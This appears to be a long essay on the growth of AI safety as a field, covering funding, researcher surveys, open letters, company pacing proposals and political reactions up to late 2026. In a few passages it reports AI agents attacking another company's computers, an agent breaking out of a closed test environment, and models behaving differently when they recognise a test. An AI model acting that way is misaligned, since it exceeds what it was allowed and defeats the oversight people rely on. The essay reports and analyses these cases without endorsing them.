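OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and politicians soon began to pay much more attention to AI. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that grants for AI governance, meaning research on laws and institutions, rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and describes this as an explosion after ChatGPT. But the annual figure had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month, so most of the proportional growth came before its release. ChatGPT may explain why grants kept growing after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, ending a charitable fund that had given AI safety an estimated $32 million in half a year.

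The change is clearer in government. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The dataset lists $159 million from the British institute, $74 million from another British agency, and smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. These governments acted after a year of rapid progress in AI and several well-publicised warnings, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much each influenced them.

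In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme that began with more than £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. The institute says the programme is needed because methods that work on today's systems may fail on more capable ones. The backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of about £5.6 million and argued that the field needs researchers outside the companies who have different ideas from those inside. CFC manufacturers also paid for university research on their own products, and the results were still useful, but this kind of funding gives critics a reason to ask who chooses the research questions.

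### The money in 2026

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its grants in this area says it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders expect to give this year. The table shows the six largest.

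| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

The estimates for all 13 total about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are guesses and that it counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own because Manifund includes a wider range of grants. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by the start of November.

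"AI safety" is also broader than alignment, so the totals include training courses, policy work, computer security and protection against engineered diseases. Even so, the largest alignment grant shows how much the technical field has grown. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the new research organisation will receive $108 million, plus $52 million if it can hire enough people and needs the computing power. The full $160 million is sixteen times Musk's donation.

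Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for spending more. First, many experts now expect AI to transform society sooner than they used to, and the head of its AI grants has come to agree, mainly because of faster progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' soaring revenue and personal experience of using AI. Second, the organisation expects many new donors and wants research groups to be ready for them. In a recruitment notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next few years, though this is not a commitment.

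The announcement mentions neither *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nor *The AI Doc*. The surge in August came five months after the film opened, so the film might look like the cause if the funder had not explained its reasons. *Superintelligence* may still deserve some indirect credit, because it helped persuade the same organisation to enter the field a decade earlier. When AI advanced, this large funder already had the staff to respond and was inclined to do so.

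These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams. Company support can end quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a new "Superalignment" team, but disbanded it the following May after both leaders left. Even so, Resolution says its grant will bring alignment research closer to "even footing" with the leading companies, which suggests that those companies still have far greater resources.

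### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers have been part of the debate about AI risk since before *Superintelligence* appeared. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when some people still considered the subject science fiction. The respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of AI that could match people at most jobs.

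The AI researcher Oren Etzioni thought Bostrom relied too heavily on such surveys and ran his own in 2016, asking when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell disagreed in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years". People can think a danger is decades away and still want research on it now, as Rowland did with ozone.

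| Survey | Answers collected | Responses | Response rate | Main subject |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Etzioni | 2016 | 80 | 41% | When superintelligence will arrive |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probabilities of future events |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | over 4,000 | 4% | Researchers' hopes and worries |

For the most widely quoted survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked all respondents to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the average was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

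The researchers also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Among people asked about any future advance in AI, 47% put the chance above 10%. Among those asked only about humans failing to control AI, 51% did, though this narrower event can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, and the gap is small enough that it could be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat the numbers as precise.

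Wording had a much larger effect on answers about dates. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues reported these differences openly and warned against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth.

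Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take the survey because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of an "AI-doomer". If many sceptics did the same, the results would make researchers look more worried than they are. Grace's team found similar response rates across most demographic groups, which makes some kinds of bias less likely but doesn't show whether the questions annoyed people.

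Support for AI safety research was stronger than belief in catastrophe. In 2023, 70% of the AI researchers surveyed thought society should give the research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. After reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but most did not think working on it at that time was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. 55% said that people's fears about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Many AI researchers therefore accepted alignment as a legitimate subject but doubted the public's reasons for worrying about it.

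Those answers are now more than three years old, and AI has changed greatly since. The UCL survey is only slightly newer, although O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues published their latest paper on it, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in March 2026. They think a few powerful voices dominate public debate, and they wanted to know whether that debate reflects what researchers believe. They let respondents describe their worries in their own words. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), reports that 3% raised existential risk, while misinformation, job losses and surveillance came up more often.

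The blog's headline goes further than the finding. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction might still name misinformation when asked for a worry. The 2023 survey found the same priorities when it offered a list of dangers, with 86% saying false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than any other danger. The two surveys therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest, because few researchers think of extinction first but many give it a probability that would be alarming for any other technology.

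Low response rates weaken both surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* contrasts the 15% response rate of its own 2023 survey with UCL's 4%. AI Impacts has an interest in making that comparison, and most of the people it invited still did not respond.

Unlike a poll, an expert panel can weigh evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February with Bengio as chair, is the field's closest equivalent to the joint ozone assessments that Robert Watson organised. It treats loss of control as a serious subject for study on which experts disagree. It cites studies of how AI might cause extinction, as well as a critique that links talk of existential risk to AI hype. The report gives the subject legitimacy without endorsing the forecast that everyone will die.

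### From philosophy to experiments

Researchers who once avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious now have many respectable places to work on it. At an established AI conference in 2016, a member of Bostrom's institute and a researcher at Google DeepMind presented a paper on how to interrupt an AI system safely. Russell opened an alignment centre at the University of California, Berkeley, the same year. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It chose 60, including projects led by economists at Yale and MIT and by physicists at Stanford. Coefficient Giving has granted $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, for an institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

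These researchers' willingness to do the work adds to the field's legitimacy, even if some of them came for the money. Researchers in many fields respond to funding, and applying for a grant does not mean believing that a catastrophe is coming. The closure of Bostrom's institute in April 2024 shows that university support has limits.

The work has also become more practical. *A genealogy of AI safety* sorts recorded events, such as new organisations, papers and grants, by subject. Philosophy and strategy made up 67% of them from 2005 to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to mid-2026, when technical research made up about 60%. In one technical area, the study of what happens inside AI models, the number of papers per year rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The 67% figure is based on only nine events, and the collection is more thorough for recent years, so the direction of the change is more reliable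 than its size.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method, has become ordinary engineering. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The number of papers on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Most of the researchers were probably trying to build better products, so this success made alignment techniques respectable but did not necessarily make the field's warnings more credible.

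The charge of speculation was fair in 2014, because Bostrom was describing machines nobody could examine. Researchers can now directly observe the behaviour of capable systems. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI launched a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving reports that the attack lasted several days and that the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, helped with an independent investigation.

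People who warn about loss of control now have a real case to study, whereas Bostrom had only thought experiments. In the 2023 survey, researchers considered eleven traits that advanced AI might have by 2043. The median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one of them, taking action to gain power. Breaking into another organisation's computers is not the same as seeking power in general, but the case is a reason to think that estimate may already be out of date.

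The incident does not show that a future system would have the aim or the ability to destroy humanity. Those claims still depend on how fast AI improves, what aims training produces, and whether people can detect and correct the bad ones. Similarly, wildfires have confirmed only one step of the nuclear winter theory. AI researchers have an advantage because they can test each new model before building the next, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently in use.

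Bengio's career shows the same change. In 2015 he thought nobody knew enough about superintelligence to do more than guess. Ten years later he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI system with as little ability as possible to act on its own. The Alignment Project now funds part of that work, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language people can read.

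## Open letters and company warnings about AI, and the opposition to them

Since 2015, people who study or build AI have published open letters about its dangers. Their requests have ranged from more research to a ban on the most capable systems.

| Date | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---:|
| January 2015 | More research on keeping AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 |
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | over 1,800 by 31 March |
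| May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | hundreds |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | 134,015 |
| July 2026 | US support for tools to slow automated AI research | 1,171 |

These totals are not comparable, because anyone could sign the 2025 statement, while only employees of AI companies could sign the July 2026 one.

### What the letters asked for and what followed

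The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was hardly a warning, since it refers only to "potential pitfalls" and never mentions extinction. Its main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice about the letter from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, puts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signers. People who later disagreed sharply signed the letter, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Oren Etzioni, who argued a year later that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, also signed. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk gave his $10 million four days after the letter for research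 to carry out its request.

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Fortune (2023) listed Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies among the signers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. None of the leading companies paused. That July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, which gave critics a reason to doubt his motives, though not those of the other signers.

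In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The signers included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about what to do could still sign it.

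This statement has the clearest documented link to a government decision. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in the speech announcing the country's AI safety institute. He then said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen. Sunak had met the heads of leading AI companies a few days before the statement came out, so the statement probably gave him expert support for something he was already considering.

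The 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely. Bengio and Hinton signed again, joined by Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The United States has since chosen to let the companies regulate themselves.

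The two letters with the smallest requests therefore have the clearest results. This does not prove that modest requests work better, since a ban on a profitable technology is much harder to get than a research grant. The pause letter may also have made the milder statement easier to sign two months later, but nobody has tested this.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

CFC manufacturers disputed the theory of ozone loss for more than a decade, whereas the leading AI companies warn the public about their own technology. In July 2026, employees of several of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

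Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This is the feedback in Bostrom's equation. The signers wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

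Amodei went further on 30 November. In an essay that January he had already given a 20,000-word warning, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside each company, with access like an employee's
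- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- controls on the overall pace of the most advanced AI

He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He thinks companies need to slow down enough to steer AI's development.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to a passage of the essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

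Some safety researchers were unimpressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries need an agreement. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

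On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

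OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N words, and the model gives the word that actually comes next at position i a probability of pᵢ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4, so a lower score means better prediction. The score is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how easy the model is to control. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

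The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. DuPont's 1975 promise about CFCs was similarly open-ended, and the company took thirteen years to act on it. OpenAI has at least reported one costly decision. According to Constantin, the company says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment.

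### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics often suspect these companies of advertising, because warning that a product might end the world makes the product sound powerful and the company sound responsible. Critics also say the companies want rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later LeCun, then at Meta, argued that such companies wanted to use regulation to eliminate open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta released such models, so he had an interest too.

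Several facts count against the simplest version of this charge. Companies seldom advertise by saying their own product could kill customers. Thomas Edison publicised the dangers of alternating current in the 1880s, but that was his rivals' system. Amodei's proposals would also restrict his own company, Anthropic. He wants companies to remain legally responsible for harm even when they have followed every regulation, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties don't apply to most start-ups.

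In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer Ojha rejected the charge that Amodei frightens people to protect his market position. She thought he felt obliged to describe what he saw coming, which is a judgement of character that outsiders have no good way to check.

Amodei's account shows that safety helps Anthropic's business. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best if Anthropic leads the industry, which also speeds up progress. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. A company can believe its warnings and profit from them, so the important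 question is whether it also makes sacrifices it would avoid if they were only advertising.

Anthropic's share sale intensified the dispute. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that the company's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few other companies have had to disclose such risks, but the disclosure is poor evidence of either sincerity or marketing, because a company can be sued for hiding serious risks from investors.

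On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares went on sale, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. Three years earlier, Amodei had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

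The signers agree on little else. Nate Soares wants to stop the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, is a leader of a movement to speed AI up. Thomas Dietterich, who thought the best-known survey of AI researchers had an "AI-doomer" outlook, also signed, as did Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, the alignment organisation that received the $160 million grant. The wording attributes the warning about AI escaping human control to Anthropic, so people could sign without believing it themselves.

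Investors do not seem to have minded. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and that the statement had passed 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The statement attacks a company's conduct and does not dispute the case for alignment research, so it differs from the backlash against Carson or Sagan. It could still hurt the field if the public does not distinguish alignment researchers from the companies that employ many of them.

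### Officials and election groups

The Trump administration has resisted regulation more than safety work. On 29 September 2026, after a series of alarming failures by AI systems, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and nothing in Basu's account suggests a penalty for breaking it. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

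The Trump administration had dismissed "doomer narratives" a year earlier, but it was now asking companies to let outsiders test their models. It had accepted part of the safety researchers' programme but not their forecasts. Huang, who signed the 2015 letter, sat beside Trump and said "safety is how trust is earned".

Parts of the industry also tried to influence who sits in Congress. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light regulation. Fifteen months later Brockman co-wrote the proposal to limit superintelligence.

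Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's election groups had done poorly and groups favouring AI safety had done well, but it did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The election was therefore a setback for opponents of regulation, although Trump can veto any new law. It gives little evidence of whether voters believe warnings of extinction.

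### Researchers who reject the warnings

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from people whose work it cited. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four AI experts had objected within days. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, such as bias and the exploitation of workers. They complained that the letter used the paper to support fears about imaginary future machines. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose the data they used and take responsibility for the results.

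These critics accept that AI needs regulation, so they oppose the warning without defending the industry. The Center for AI Safety replied that governments should address both immediate risks and the risk of extinction. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the public, at least, can worry about both kinds of risk.

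Other scientists reject the extinction claim itself. LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Bengio and Hinton, called the fear of AI taking over "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. He thought people were projecting human nature onto machines, and that nobody would have to build a system that turned out to be unsafe.

Bostrom had already answered the point about human nature, since his argument does not depend on machines desiring power. The claim that people can decline to build an unsafe system now looks weaker. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a statement saying that competition makes it hard for any company to hold back, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers before the statement appeared. LeCun was right that a catastrophe depends on human choices, and Amodei holds the same view.

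### The "crying wolf" dispute

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. Another speaker said that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world, but there is little sign that experts of the time expected either technology to destroy humanity. The fears were of local harm. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers were frightened after overhead wires electrocuted people.

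Roose's charge is harder to dismiss, and checking it means comparing what people said with what happened. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. Many people remember this as the company saying the model was too dangerous to release.

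OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Its fears proved excessive for GPT-2, though people later used better models for all the purposes it had feared. Newspapers reported the episode as a false alarm, although OpenAI had not predicted a catastrophe as NASA had over the Arctic. The company's unusual secrecy made it easy to report the episode this way.

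The pause letter and the extinction statement did not predict a date either. Hinton did, saying in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Neither forecast can be called a failure yet, because Hinton's range runs to 2043 and Amodei's to 2030.

Some advocates did draw the line for dangerous systems too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict controls for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, because it thought they might pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by the words or word fragments in its training data, and then by six. Meta had already released a model called Llama 2 with 70 billion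 parameters, which it had trained on 2 trillion fragments:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

This is more than eight times the lower limit, and the model caused no disaster. People can propose regulation without predicting a disaster, just as they install smoke alarms without expecting a fire. But readers who hear that a type of system might threaten humanity, and then see such systems cause no disaster, will reasonably trust the next warning less.

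Advocates who avoid giving dates are harder to prove wrong than Ehrlich was, but their warnings also cannot gain credibility by coming true in stages, as the warnings about ozone did. Yudkowsky, for example, has generally refused to say when he expects a catastrophe.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. In the 1990s programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. They spent years fixing the fault, little went wrong, and many people now remember the affair as a needless panic. AI researchers cannot rely heavily on this example, because the programmers could point to the faulty code and knew how to repair it, while alignment researchers have not agreed on what would solve their problem.

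### Speaking bluntly or cautiously

Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time magazine is the usual example of bluntness. He wrote that the pause letter asked for too little, and that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs elsewhere. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, published soon afterwards, accepted the logic but called the article "lousy communication" because it did not explain to ordinary readers why losing control of AI would be worse than a nuclear war, or how countries would reach the agreements he wanted. The essay recommended hopeful messages, early victories and patient work with officials.

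Amodei has tried to distance himself from people like Yudkowsky. In his January 2026 essay he criticised "doomerism", which he described as thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". Some safety researchers replied that this made a serious estimate of high risk sound like fanaticism. Amodei rejects a pause and signed Trump's accord, but by September Basu was still able to call him a "MAGA bogeyman", a villain to Trump's supporters.

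This is weak evidence against moderation, because officials may have disliked the policy Amodei supported more than his tone. The company he runs opposed some of the administration's plans, and he fought an attempt in 2025 to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Rowland also lost influence with officials after recommending a ban.

### Comparisons with earlier dangers

The 2023 statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks found this hopeful, arguing that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and could do so again. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Stanford, called the comparison misleadingly simple. It argued that AI resembles nuclear winter more than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, because AI disrupts connected systems in uncertain ways. It cited disinformation, political division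 and fake media as examples that were already happening.

The comparison with nuclear winter suits gradual harms well. A nuclear winter would kill mainly through failed harvests and broken trade, and AI might likewise do most of its damage through unintended effects. The comparison does not fit the argument about loss of control, which concerns a system that might work against the people trying to stop it, because nuclear winter involves nothing similar. Sagan also presented nuclear winter with a sharp threshold and an urgent policy, yet scientists were still arguing about the smoke forty years later. The essay's opening does not draw a warning from this history.

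Climate campaigners have offered more practical advice. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay, one of them regrets that the movement presented 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, when scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. After 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The campaigner sees the same mistake in arguments over the exact date when AI will match human intelligence. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* makes a similar point but allows one exception, since AI might escape human control at some particular level of ability, though nobody knows what that level is.

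The campaigner also thinks climate advocates relied too much on facts and fear. In a survey by Anthropic, 64% of people were concerned about job losses, while AI turning against its makers came last at 27%. At a United Nations meeting on AI, a call to protect children drew the loudest applause. The themes ranked in much the same order in Trippenbach's experiment. A field that leads with jobs and children may win more support, but that support may not go to alignment research, which does little to save jobs.

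A crisis may not be enough to change policy either. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, commentators expressed shock, others pointed out that the company had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, and coverage shifted to other stories. The campaigner had seen the same thing after floods and heatwaves, and concluded that AI safety needs a broad public movement to keep up the pressure. That view seems slightly too pessimistic, since officials did respond to the year's failures with the White House accord, though it contained only voluntary promises.

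Both climate essays acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI, which should make it easier to regulate. But AI, unlike coal, has been promoted as a way to cure cancer, which may make regulation harder. Climate scientists also had decades to build a consensus and could measure the warming with thermometers.
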